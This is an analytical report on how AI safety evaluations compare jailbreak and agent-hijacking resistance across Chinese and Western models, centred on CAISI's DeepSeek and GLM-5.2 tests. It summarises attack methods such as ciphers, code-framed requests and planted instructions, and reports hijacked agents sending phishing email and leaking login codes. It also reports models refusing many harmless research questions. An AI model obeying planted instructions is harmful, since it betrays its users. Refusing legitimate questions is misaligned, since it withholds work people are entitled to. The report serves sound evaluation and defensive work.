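In July 2026, the security company F5 found a similar spread on its own index, where 100 is the safest score. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest at 93, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 81, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at 74 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 47. F5 concluded that a model's provider, family and capability are all unreliable predictors of how well it resists jailbreaks.

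Developers can introduce the same blind spot when they choose reference models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, uses Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as outside references in its chat tests and adds GLM-5.2 in its tests of AI agents. These are sensible choices for comparing K2-Horizon with strong open models, but they produce another set of scores for Chinese models with no scores for Llama, Mistral or gpt-oss to compare them with.

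### Resisting jailbreaks and refusing plain requests

The largest of these comparisons, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, ran 46 tests on 121 models. The researchers ran open-weight models on their own machines and tested closed ones through the companies' services, with the moderation filters left on.

The jailbreak score averages results from three kinds of attack. One uses manipulative instructions and role-play, another hides the request in a code or cipher, and the third has a language model rewrite the prompt until it works. Other scores measure how well each model handled openly harmful material and how often it answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Higher is better in every column.

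| Model | Jailbreaks | Openly harmful requests | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude 4.5 (closed) | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.9 | 98.2 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.6 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| Phi-4 | 56.8 | 99.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.8 | 97.4 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had the best jailbreak score in the published top 20, ahead of Claude, even though Qwen3.5 had no company filter in front of it. It beat DeepSeek-R1 by almost 48 points. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that testers often criticise, was only four points apart from Llama 3.3, an American model they often defend, and both were near the bottom.

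On openly harmful requests the order is very different. Llama scores 8.5 points higher than Qwen3.5, and Phi-4, which did poorly against jailbreaks, has the highest score in the table. Someone could therefore use correct figures to make Qwen look dangerous by citing this column or to defend it by citing the previous one.

Deniz and colleagues also found that models with better jailbreak scores tended to refuse more harmless questions, with a correlation of −0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions. Llama answered the most harmless questions of the seven models here, and gpt-oss the fewest. A jailbreak test on its own would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Meta may have accepted weaker resistance to make its model more useful, but a national comparison of jailbreak rates would show only the weaker resistance.

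A model's resistance to one type of attack was also a poor predictor of its resistance to others. In the jailbreak tests, the average difference between a model's best and worst category was 47 points. That is larger than most gaps between Chinese and Western models in any study here, so testing with a single attack can easily give the wrong ranking.

One of the tested models, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the judges for the openly harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues rescored the whole suite with two general-purpose judges and found nearly perfect agreement, which makes bias towards its own responses unlikely.

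### The language of the test

Most of these tests were in English, but *Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also has a Chinese version. The researchers work at Alibaba and used its QwQ-32B model to judge the answers, including those from Alibaba's own Qwen models.

The researchers translated 100 harmful requests from a public English collection into Chinese. They then sorted 15 attack methods into three levels by how much reasoning it takes to recognize the harmful request. Level 1 is the plain request. Level 2 takes a little reasoning, such as when the request's words are shuffled or the request is hidden inside a long text. Level 3 takes much more, such as when the request is written as computer code.

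The overall rates in the table average all three levels.

| Model | English, level 2 | Chinese, level 2 | English, overall | Chinese, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 30% | 13.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 24% | 16.7% | 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 66% | 61.3% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 21% | 45.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 21% | 31.6% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 19% | 27.7% | 19.7% |
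| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 14% | 30.3% | 19.7% |

In one team's tests, attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 13.6 points more often than attacks on Llama 3.1 70B in English, but 10.7 points less often in Chinese.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Llama and Mistral are safer in English and Qwen3 in Chinese. Their results support this for Llama and the smaller Mistral, but Mistral Large did much better in Chinese. The conclusion holds only partly for Qwen3, because its advantage in Chinese comes mainly from level 3, where the attacks differ between the languages. The English set includes the most effective attack, which is written as code, while the Chinese set includes attacks based on riddles, acrostic poems and characters split into their parts.

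Level 2 is a cleaner comparison because all six of its attack methods appear in both languages. The three Qwen3 models averaged 17.5% in English and 18.1% in Chinese, while the two Llama models went from 4% to 27%. The gap between the two groups moved by more than 20 points because Llama did worse in Chinese. Meta's safety training seems to have carried over poorly to Chinese, which probably made up little of it.

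An English-only test therefore measures Western models where their safety training is probably strongest. That may be the right test for a company whose customers write in English, but it does not fully measure how easily criminals can misuse a model, because an attacker can translate a request before sending it. If the attacker uses whichever language works better, the English gap between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B disappears, and both have an overall rate of 30.3%.

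The Superagent study also used only English, as did the chat tests in *K2-Horizon*. Yucesoy and Erdogan recommend adding local languages for governments and companies that want to run their own models.

### Holding the base model constant

DeepSeek's distilled R1 models allow a more controlled comparison between Llama and DeepSeek because DeepSeek built them from other companies' models. R1-70B started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so differences between the two come from DeepSeek's further training.

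Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared them shortly after R1's release in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The researchers, from two University of California campuses and Cisco Research, also tested the full R1, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's closed o3-mini, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70B | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, general harmful requests | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
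| Safe answers, help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Safe answers, misuse of a code-running tool | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Jailbreak ASR (lower is safer) | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |

The added training made Llama less safe on all three kinds of openly harmful request. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it accidentally weakened Meta's refusal training. Instructions planted in the input also misled R1-70B 39% of the time, compared with 25% for the original.

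Under jailbreaks the result reversed, and the distilled model complied less often than the original Llama, although the researchers write that distillation reduced safety in every test. The test used 810 prompts, so the 7.5-point difference is unlikely to be chance. They noticed that the reasoning models sometimes recognized the danger while thinking and then answered safely. But when those models did comply, their answers were more detailed and more useful to an attacker, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

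The jailbreak row also allows a real version of the subtraction that earlier used invented figures. The gap between R1 and the closed American model divides as follows:

(R1 − o3-mini) = (R1 − Llama 3.3) + (Llama 3.3 − o3-mini)

17.3 = −8.2 + 25.5

R1 scored 17 points worse than o3-mini, which a tester comparing only those two models would have reported as a Chinese disadvantage. But Llama, an American open-weight model, did worse than R1, so it trailed o3-mini, an American closed model, by even more. On help with cyberattacks, however, R1 was almost 20 points less safe than Llama.

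R1 also did better than V3 under these jailbreaks, the opposite of what DeepSeek found with its own jailbreak templates.

Most other distillation studies also found that the process weakens safeguards on plain requests, by varying amounts. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a loss of safety across the distilled R1 series in Chinese. The same researchers then gave the models extra safety training, which made them safer than the originals with no notable loss of reasoning ability. This suggests that DeepSeek could have repaired the damage before release.

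*Strata-Sword* contains an exception. DeepSeek's distilled R1-0528 8B, which started as Qwen3-8B, had an overall rate of 16% in English, compared with 31.6% for the original. Zhao and colleagues write that its safety in Chinese got worse, but they compare it with Qwen3-14B. Compared with Qwen3-8B, their results show a small improvement, from 26.1% to 24%.

Deniz and colleagues report a much larger drop, in which distillation from R1 cut a model's robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. That score measures whether small changes to a sentence confuse the model on ordinary language tasks, so it isn't evidence about how the model responds to harmful requests.

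It is also hard to assign a nationality to these distilled models. R1-70B has an American base model, Chinese additional training and a Chinese name. If it fails a test, Meta and DeepSeek may both have contributed.

### Where each study draws the line

In the table, a line between countries means that Chinese open-weight models did worse as a group than Western open-weight ones. A line between developers means that companies from the same country differed widely, and a line between open and closed means that closed models did clearly better. A dash means the published figures aren't enough to tell. The table includes DeepSeek's own tests of R1 because they placed Alibaba's model with the American ones.

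None of these sets of results covers Kimi, Qwen, gpt-oss and Mistral together.

| Study | Western open-weight models | Countries | Developers | Open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Death by a Thousand Prompts* | Mistral, Llama, Phi, gpt-oss, Gemma | No | Yes | – |
| Tong and colleagues | Llama | No | Yes, and between versions | Weakly |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | gpt-oss | Possibly, but only one Western developer | – | – |
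| Yucesoy and Erdogan, standard benchmarks | Nemotron | No | Yes, DeepSeek behind Kimi | No |
| Yucesoy and Erdogan, adaptive attack | Nemotron | No | Weakly | Yes |
| Kerravala, on Holistic AI | None | – | Yes | No, MiniMax matched Claude |
| F5 | None in the figures above | – | Yes | – |
| Deniz and colleagues, jailbreaks | gpt-oss, Gemma, Phi, Llama | No | Yes | No |
| Maple and colleagues | gpt-oss, Gemma, Liquid AI | No | No, size matters more | – |
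| Zhao and colleagues | Llama, Mistral | Depends on language | Yes | Mostly |
| Zhou and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama | No | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek on R1 | None | – | Yes | – |

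## Choice of baseline in the US government's 2025 test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models. Only one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were closed. CAISI ran the models on 19 benchmarks and published six key findings, two of which concern security.

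R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for the "U.S. reference models". In the agent hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than "U.S. frontier models" to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. The two findings are easy to confuse because 94% is, by coincidence, also about 12 times 8%. CAISI used R1-0528 for both because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the choice of DeepSeek model didn't inflate either gap.

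### What the 8% covers

CAISI's release gives one jailbreak figure for the American side and doesn't list the models it covers. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied in 5% to 12% of cases and DeepSeek's in 95% to 100%. DeepSeek's range starts just above the 94% in the release, so the two sources probably cover slightly different sets of requests or models.

Whether the 8% jailbreak average includes gpt-oss matters most, because gpt-oss was the only American model in the evaluation that anyone could download. If it belongs to the group that TechRepublic describes, it complied at most 12% of the time, and DeepSeek trailed an American open-weight model by more than 80 points. If CAISI left it out, the 8% covers only closed models. Other testers' results make the first possibility plausible. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, none of 96 jailbreak prompts worked on the larger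 gpt-oss, while 39.6% worked on R1-0528.

That test also shows how much the 94% rate depends on the attack. Two teams tested the same DeepSeek model with ready-made jailbreaks and got rates 54 percentage points apart. FlagEval also ranked V3.1 as safer than R1-0528, the reverse of CAISI's ranking.

CAISI didn't name the jailbreak or give the number of requests in its release. But even with only 50 requests to each side, the 95% interval would be about 84% to 98% for DeepSeek and 3% to 19% for the American models, so chance can't explain the gap.

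How CAISI ran the models is a bigger uncertainty. TechRepublic reports that it used local copies of the weights instead of the developers' services, but that can be true only of DeepSeek and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If CAISI used the companies' ordinary services for the closed models, any filters there helped produce the 8%, while DeepSeek's models had only their refusal training. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 with and without its filter showed a gap almost as wide, so hosting alone can make a very large difference.

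### Hijacked agents

CAISI described its hijacking tests in an earlier post. It used AgentDojo, a public framework with four simulated environments, each with its own tools. A hijacking succeeds if an agent working on a legitimate task completes a malicious one planted in its data. CAISI added its own scenarios and attacks, and found that an American model did much worse against attacks designed for that model than against the standard ones.

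In simulations for the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The published rates behind the "12 times" figure vary by task. According to TechRepublic, DeepSeek's R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, a ratio of about nine. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so the ratio is infinite. The differences of 33 and 48 percentage points are both serious, and they are more useful to a buyer than an average ratio.

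The low American rates may not hold for other attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that a set of attacks using planted instructions succeeded 62.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 42.9% against GPT-5.4 and 41.3% against gpt-oss-120b. The attacks and most of the models are different from CAISI's, so these rates don't contradict the 4%, but they do mean that 4% shouldn't be treated as a stable property of American models. The rates for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 and open-weight gpt-oss-120b were less than two points apart.

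CAISI's phrase "U.S. frontier models" doesn't make clear whether the hijacking average includes gpt-oss. In a later post, CAISI repeated the finding as a comparison with "leading U.S. models". *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what happens with an open-weight baseline. It tested a model from the K2-Horizon family, whose developer is not Chinese, and three Chinese models on the same tasks, with the same software running the agents.

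| Test | K2-Horizon | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused openly malicious tasks (194) | 58.2% | 58.8% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| Fully refused planted instructions (40) | 2.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Kept harm below the level of usable help, planted instructions (40) | 37.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek did as well as K2-Horizon or better in every row, and the other two Chinese models did better still on openly malicious tasks. Forty tasks are too few to separate 37.5% from 40%, a difference of one task. But K2-Horizon's own developers published this table, and they had no reason to make their model, which comes last or nearly last, look worse than it was. It seems normal for agents built on open-weight models to follow planted instructions.

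### Hartford's "hit piece" argument

Eric Hartford, who wrote the most detailed public attack on the evaluation, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He notes at the end of his essay that he makes uncensored models such as Dolphin. That work depends on people seeing weak refusals as user freedom rather than a defect, so he isn't neutral about jailbreak tests.

Hartford spends much of the essay arguing that DeepSeek's weights don't hide spyware or backdoors, which CAISI's findings don't claim. He invites readers to run the weights at home and watch the network traffic, which he says will show no data leaving the machine. He is right about a model that only produces text, and right that sending prompts to DeepSeek's servers in China is a separate risk from running a downloaded copy. But running the model locally doesn't protect against hijacking. A hijacked agent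 that can read email and open web pages can send a password to an attacker as easily from a server in the US as from one in China.

Hartford's complaints about the comparison itself are stronger. His main one is that CAISI "didn't compare to other open models", and he asks where Llama, Mistral and Falcon (a model family from Abu Dhabi) were. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the evaluation included gpt-oss, which is an open model. Hartford mentions gpt-oss elsewhere in the essay, calling the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

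Published tests mostly don't support that description, at least when the attacker only writes prompts. The larger gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's R1 models in both the Qatar team's and FlagEval's tests. OpenAI's open models are weaker in long conversations. Cisco concluded in a post that none of the several gpt-oss variants it covered gave adequate protection by itself, "especially in conversational use cases". But in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, conversational attacks succeeded twice as often against DeepSeek V3.1 as against the smaller gpt-oss.

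The missing Llama and Mistral are a real gap, precisely because gpt-oss is unusually resistant for an open-weight model. *Breaking the Code* (2025), published a month after CAISI's report, supplies part of the missing comparison. The researchers tried to get AI coding agents to write malicious programs and then checked whether the programs worked. Their strictest measure is the share of attempts that produced attack code that ran to completion without errors:

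| Model | Developer | Working attack code | R1's rate minus this |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (open-weight) | 41.52% | – |
| Mistral Large | Mistral (open-weight) | 41.17% | 0.35 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (open-weight) | 33.67% | 7.85 points |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI (closed) | 19.35% | 22.17 points |
| o1 | OpenAI (closed) | 10.26% | 31.26 points |

R1 and Mistral Large were practically equal, and a Chinese model did better than the French one. When the researchers gave the agent only a written prompt and no existing code, more than 70% of the attacks succeeded against R1, Mistral Large and two Llama models.

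Disguising the requests narrowed the gap between R1 and Qwen3. Attacks that openly stated their malicious purpose succeeded 63.75% of the time against R1 but only 26.25% against Qwen3. When the researchers removed the words that revealed this purpose, the rates rose to 92.16% and 71.57%. R1 therefore had weak defences even against undisguised requests, which fits CAISI's result. Hartford doesn't deny that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak.

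CAISI's choice of closed models was narrow too, and all four American models in its baseline came from OpenAI or Anthropic. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, noted that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, which had a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. OpenAI and Anthropic both did well in Cisco's 2026 tests, while Grok with its reasoning off had the worst result in conversation. CAISI's American average therefore represents what seem to be the two most careful American developers, and it may be far below the rate for American models as a whole.

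#### Older American models

Hartford also objects that CAISI "didn't compare to early U.S. models" and asks how GPT-3 would have done in 2020. Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-3 would not be very informative, because GPT-3 came out before developers routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests. It would be fairer to ask that CAISI compare models of similar age, and it mostly did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 within a week of R1-0528 in May 2025, and GPT-5, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 all came out that August. Only the original R1 was clearly older than the U.S. models.

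Older American models would still have helped show how quickly developers improve. GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, complied with 86% of requests in Cisco's January 2025 test. If CAISI had included it and found a similar rate, readers could have judged whether DeepSeek was careless or roughly a year behind. CAISI (2026) has since adopted this approach, explicitly aiming to compare GLM-5.2 with earlier frontier models from both countries.

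#### Private benchmarks

Hartford's third objection is that CAISI "used secret benchmarks" that nobody else can reproduce, which he calls "advocacy research". The release describes some benchmarks as private, built with universities and other federal agencies. Others were public, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The jailbreak prompts were also public, according to TechRepublic, so his objection applies more to the capability scores than to the 94% jailbreak result.

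When test questions are private, outsiders can't check whether the test treats both sides fairly, which matters when the tester belongs to one of the governments involved. But developers can't train a model on the questions. That matters for safety too, since Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra kept up with Claude in the Superagent study only until they faced new attacks. A developer can also overstate its model's performance without cheating. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI found developers' self-reported software scores tended to be optimistic, and attributed the differences to factors such as token budgets and the tools given to the agent.

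Some checking is possible even when test questions stay private. For its 2026 test of DeepSeek V4, CAISI first reproduced the developer's score on a public science benchmark to make sure it had set up the model correctly. It could go further by publishing a few sample questions, releasing each private test after retiring it, or letting an institute in another country run the same files.

Hartford's related complaint, that CAISI gave "no methodology" for its claim about cost, is mistaken. CAISI measured what each model cost to complete the same tasks, rather than comparing prices per token, and an appendix to its report defines how it weighted tokens.

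#### Political framing

Hartford calls the evaluation "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation", and cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the result showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He also wrote on X, as Tom's Hardware reported, that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security".

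The scores may be accurate, but Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond the evaluation. It tested only one foreign developer, so it can't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. The release also includes little that is favourable to DeepSeek. Daily Security Review mentions that V3.1 had improved on earlier versions, especially at software engineering, and that its gap with the US models was narrower on question answering and some tests of knowledge. Neither point is among the six key findings.

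CAISI's instructions also determined what it looked for. Hartford complains that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias, and the test was clearly asymmetric in this respect. CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to see whether models repeated Communist Party narratives, and reported that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as American models. TechRepublic gives V3.1's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. These questions can show that DeepSeek leans towards Beijing's account of events, but not whether American models lean towards Washington's.

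### Who defended the findings

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the report as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, told Axios that the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert". He compared their spread to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company that Washington has restricted on security grounds.

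Kaushik applies a result about DeepSeek to Chinese models in general, and Lutnick similarly applies it to foreign models. CAISI tested no other Chinese developer's models for jailbreaks or hijacking in 2025. The Chinese models GLM-4.5-Air and MiniMax M2 did better than several Western ones in the Cisco and Holistic AI tests published that November.

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped that the report would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. For that purpose, OpenAI and Anthropic are a sensible baseline, since an official who can't use DeepSeek would probably turn to a closed American service and not to a private copy of Llama. The choice of which DeepSeek product to test suits that purpose less well, because people who use DeepSeek on an office phone mostly do so through the company's app, which adds a filter to the model, while CAISI apparently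 tested the weights without it. The filter would probably lower the jailbreak rate, but it wouldn't stop data from going to China, which is a separate and perhaps better argument for the ban.

CAISI's findings are compatible with those of Murphy and colleagues, who had found that R1's guardrails were not exceptional. Murphy and colleagues mainly described an attacker who retrains a model, while CAISI tested one who only writes prompts. A closed model with good filters has an advantage against the second kind of attacker, and CAISI measured that advantage. A company can't use that result to judge whether DeepSeek's downloadable weights are worse than Mistral's.

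### What different baselines answer

A baseline represents what someone would otherwise use, or what a competent developer would otherwise have done. The right baseline depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform.

One possible baseline is the best available model. It suits a government office that can buy any product and wants to know how much safety it would give up by choosing DeepSeek over the most secure one. The closed product should be tested with all its filters, because the office would get those too.

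Stanford HAI lists openness near the top of the factors that adopters consider, alongside performance on the relevant tasks. A company that needs to run a model on its own machines can't choose GPT-5 or Claude, so the useful baseline is the Western model it would download instead, such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma or gpt-oss. Every model should run with the same filters or with none.

Someone judging how careful a developer was needs to compare its model with one of equal ability or age. Matching by date allows for the field's progress, because a developer in January 2025 couldn't copy defences that appeared in August. Matching by ability matters because a jailbreak is more useful on a stronger model. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5 solved 74% of the Cybench hacking challenges and DeepSeek V3.1 only 40%, so a criminal who jailbreaks DeepSeek gets a model that complies more readily but is less skilled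 at hacking.

Cisco's test of R1 shows how far the answer moves with the question. R1's own score is 100% in every row:

| Baseline | American model | Its ASR | Gap to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest substitute, the only other downloadable model | Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 4 points |
| Average of all five American models | – | 61.6% | 38.4 points |
| Most resistant model, and the nearest in kind | o1-preview | 26% | 74 points |

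In the last row, o1-preview was both the most resistant model in Cisco's test and the one most like R1, since both work through a problem at length before answering. Comparing R1 with a model of similar ability therefore doesn't make DeepSeek look better. The gap narrows to four points only when R1 is compared with Llama, another model people could download, which did almost as badly.

The average in the middle row is the least useful of the three figures, because people choose individual models rather than an average of five, and because its value depends on which models are included. CAISI's 8% appears to be such an average. If all four of its American models complied 8% of the time, adding Llama and Mistral at an invented rate of 90% each would have raised the average to (4 × 8 + 2 × 90) ÷ 6 = 35%. DeepSeek's gap would have shrunk from 86 points to 59 without any change to the models.

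CAISI used different baselines for different findings in the same evaluation, as its release and the press accounts show:

| Finding | American baseline | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model on each benchmark | Best available |
| Cost | GPT-5-mini, chosen to match V3.1 | Equal ability |
| Use on OpenRouter | An American open-weight model | Closest substitute |
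| Jailbreaks | "U.S. reference models" | Group figure |
| Hijacking | "U.S. frontier models" | Group figure, probably of the best available |

To compare cost, CAISI paired V3.1 with a smaller American model of similar performance and acknowledged that the match was imperfect. To compare popularity, it set V3.1's 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter against the first month of an American open-weight model, which must be gpt-oss, and found V3.1 about 25% ahead. CAISI therefore already treated gpt-oss as DeepSeek's market rival. If CAISI had also used gpt-oss as the baseline for its headline security findings, it would have answered most of Hartford's main complaint, and the gap would probably still have been large. Adding Llama and Mistral would have answered the rest, though the result is harder to predict.

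## Safeguard settings in the 2026 tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi and DeepSeek V4

The release and press accounts of CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation leave it unclear whether the closed American models had their companies' filters switched on. CAISI's next test of a Chinese developer's safeguards, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), explains in an appendix how each model was run. In the safeguard tests, the American models, all closed, had their filters on, while the Chinese open-weight models had no filters.

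### Results for GLM-5.2

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with four American models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and two other Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6).

| Test | What CAISI ran | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single messages, plain and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without the jailbreak |
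| Building attacks as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, plain and with a public jailbreak | Answered more than the American models, less than the other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks, across four malicious tasks and three hiding places | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for an attack that works, run five times | Held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones |

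CAISI included a malicious or unauthorized purpose in each of the 30 cyber requests because defenders need help with many of the same hacking tasks as attackers. A refusal means little if the request could have come from either.

Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model raises the measured rate. Suppose that every jailbreak really works on 5% of requests. On a set of 30 requests, the chance that a given jailbreak works three times or fewer is 0.939. If the jailbreaks succeed independently, the chance that at least one of the 30 works four times or more is

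1 − 0.939³⁰ ≈ 0.85

The reported rate would then usually be 13% or higher, even though no jailbreak has a true success rate above 5%. Because this procedure overstates how well attacks work, GLM-5.2's refusal of most requests is a good sign. For the public hijacking attacks, CAISI avoided the problem by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and scoring it on another.

CAISI also measured how useful the answers were by counting the relevant keywords in each. The best jailbreak tended to lower GLM-5.2's score.

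The ten agent tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In each task, the model gets a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from 0% to about 28%.

CAISI's biology test scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right. A model that confidently gives useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gives correct ones.

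In its section on hijacking, CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. In its executive summary, it limits the claim to the other Chinese models it evaluated. The evidence supports only this narrower claim, because the test doesn't show how gpt-oss or Llama would have done.

### CAISI's reason for its settings, and the objection

CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends and checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. It tested the American models through commercial cloud services, with any specialised classifiers their developers had added.

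For realism, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them and the Chinese ones as they would run on a user's own machine. That makes sense to anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker who can download a model will not install a filter. With its filters switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If GPT-5.5's filters stopped nine tasks out of ten (an invented figure), an attacker would score about 4% with it and 21% with GLM-5.2, so the weaker model would be more useful to them. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," said Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI, as quoted by The Next Web.

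The objection is that the settings mix up two causes. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers depends on a starting level, its country and its filters:

rate = a + b × (Chinese) + c × (no filters)

Every Chinese model in the safeguard tests ran without filters and every American model ran with them, so the tests can only measure the combined effect of coming from a Chinese developer and running without filters. More prompts or better judges would not help. To separate the two effects, CAISI would have needed at least one American model without filters or one Chinese model with them. Its finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than "reference U.S. models" is correct, but it is easy to mistake the combined effect for the effect of coming from a Chinese developer.

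CAISI's reason also does not explain why the comparison includes no American open-weight models. Someone who downloads gpt-oss or Nemotron also runs it without OpenAI's or Nvidia's filters, so the same reasoning would call for testing one of them alongside GLM-5.2 under the same settings.

The comparisons among the Chinese models don't have this problem, because those models all ran without filters. These are the report's cleanest safeguard results, and they favour GLM-5.2, which answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models and appeared harder to hijack.

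In its capability tests, unlike in its safeguard tests, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to see how much the models could do. The report's capability and safeguard charts therefore describe different versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and only a few testing bodies can use the more capable versions. The charts don't show that any single version of GPT-5.5 is both much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and much less willing to help.

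It also means that CAISI already had access to American models without filters. It could have sent them the same 30 cyber requests and biology questions to see how much OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models themselves to refuse. CAISI published no such result. The companies may have allowed unfiltered access only for capability tests, but CAISI, as a government institute, is one of the few testers that could ask to test refusals too.

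### Why SaferAI saw no refusals

SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and according to The Next Web the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 seems to contradict CAISI's earlier finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests.

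The difference in cyber results probably comes from the type of request. SaferAI was measuring capability, so its tasks probably had no stated criminal purpose. CAISI's 30 requests did, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. When CAISI gave the model exploit-building tasks without openly malicious framing, CAISI got the same result as SaferAI. GLM-5.2 seems to respond much more to stated bad intentions than to the danger of the task.

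*RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard covering 22 models, shows the same thing within one test. It sorts biological research prompts into harmless, borderline and dual-use (useful for both good and harm), with 47 prompts at each level, and gives each model every prompt five times. A separate control set of 75 trials contains prompts that any model should refuse. GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, refused none of the harmless or borderline prompts, 9% of the dual-use ones and about 73% of the control set. The 95% interval for the last figure is 62% to 82%, or wider if the trials repeat a smaller number of prompts. Depending on the prompts used, a tester could accurately report that GLM-5 refuses almost nothing or that it refuses most dangerous requests.

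The leaderboard also gives some reason to be careful with CAISI's biology result, because CAISI's American reference models refused many of the harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of them, GPT-5.5 58%, Opus 4.8 57% and Opus 4.6 33%. Some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and these models may come from their refusing legitimate questions from ordinary researchers.

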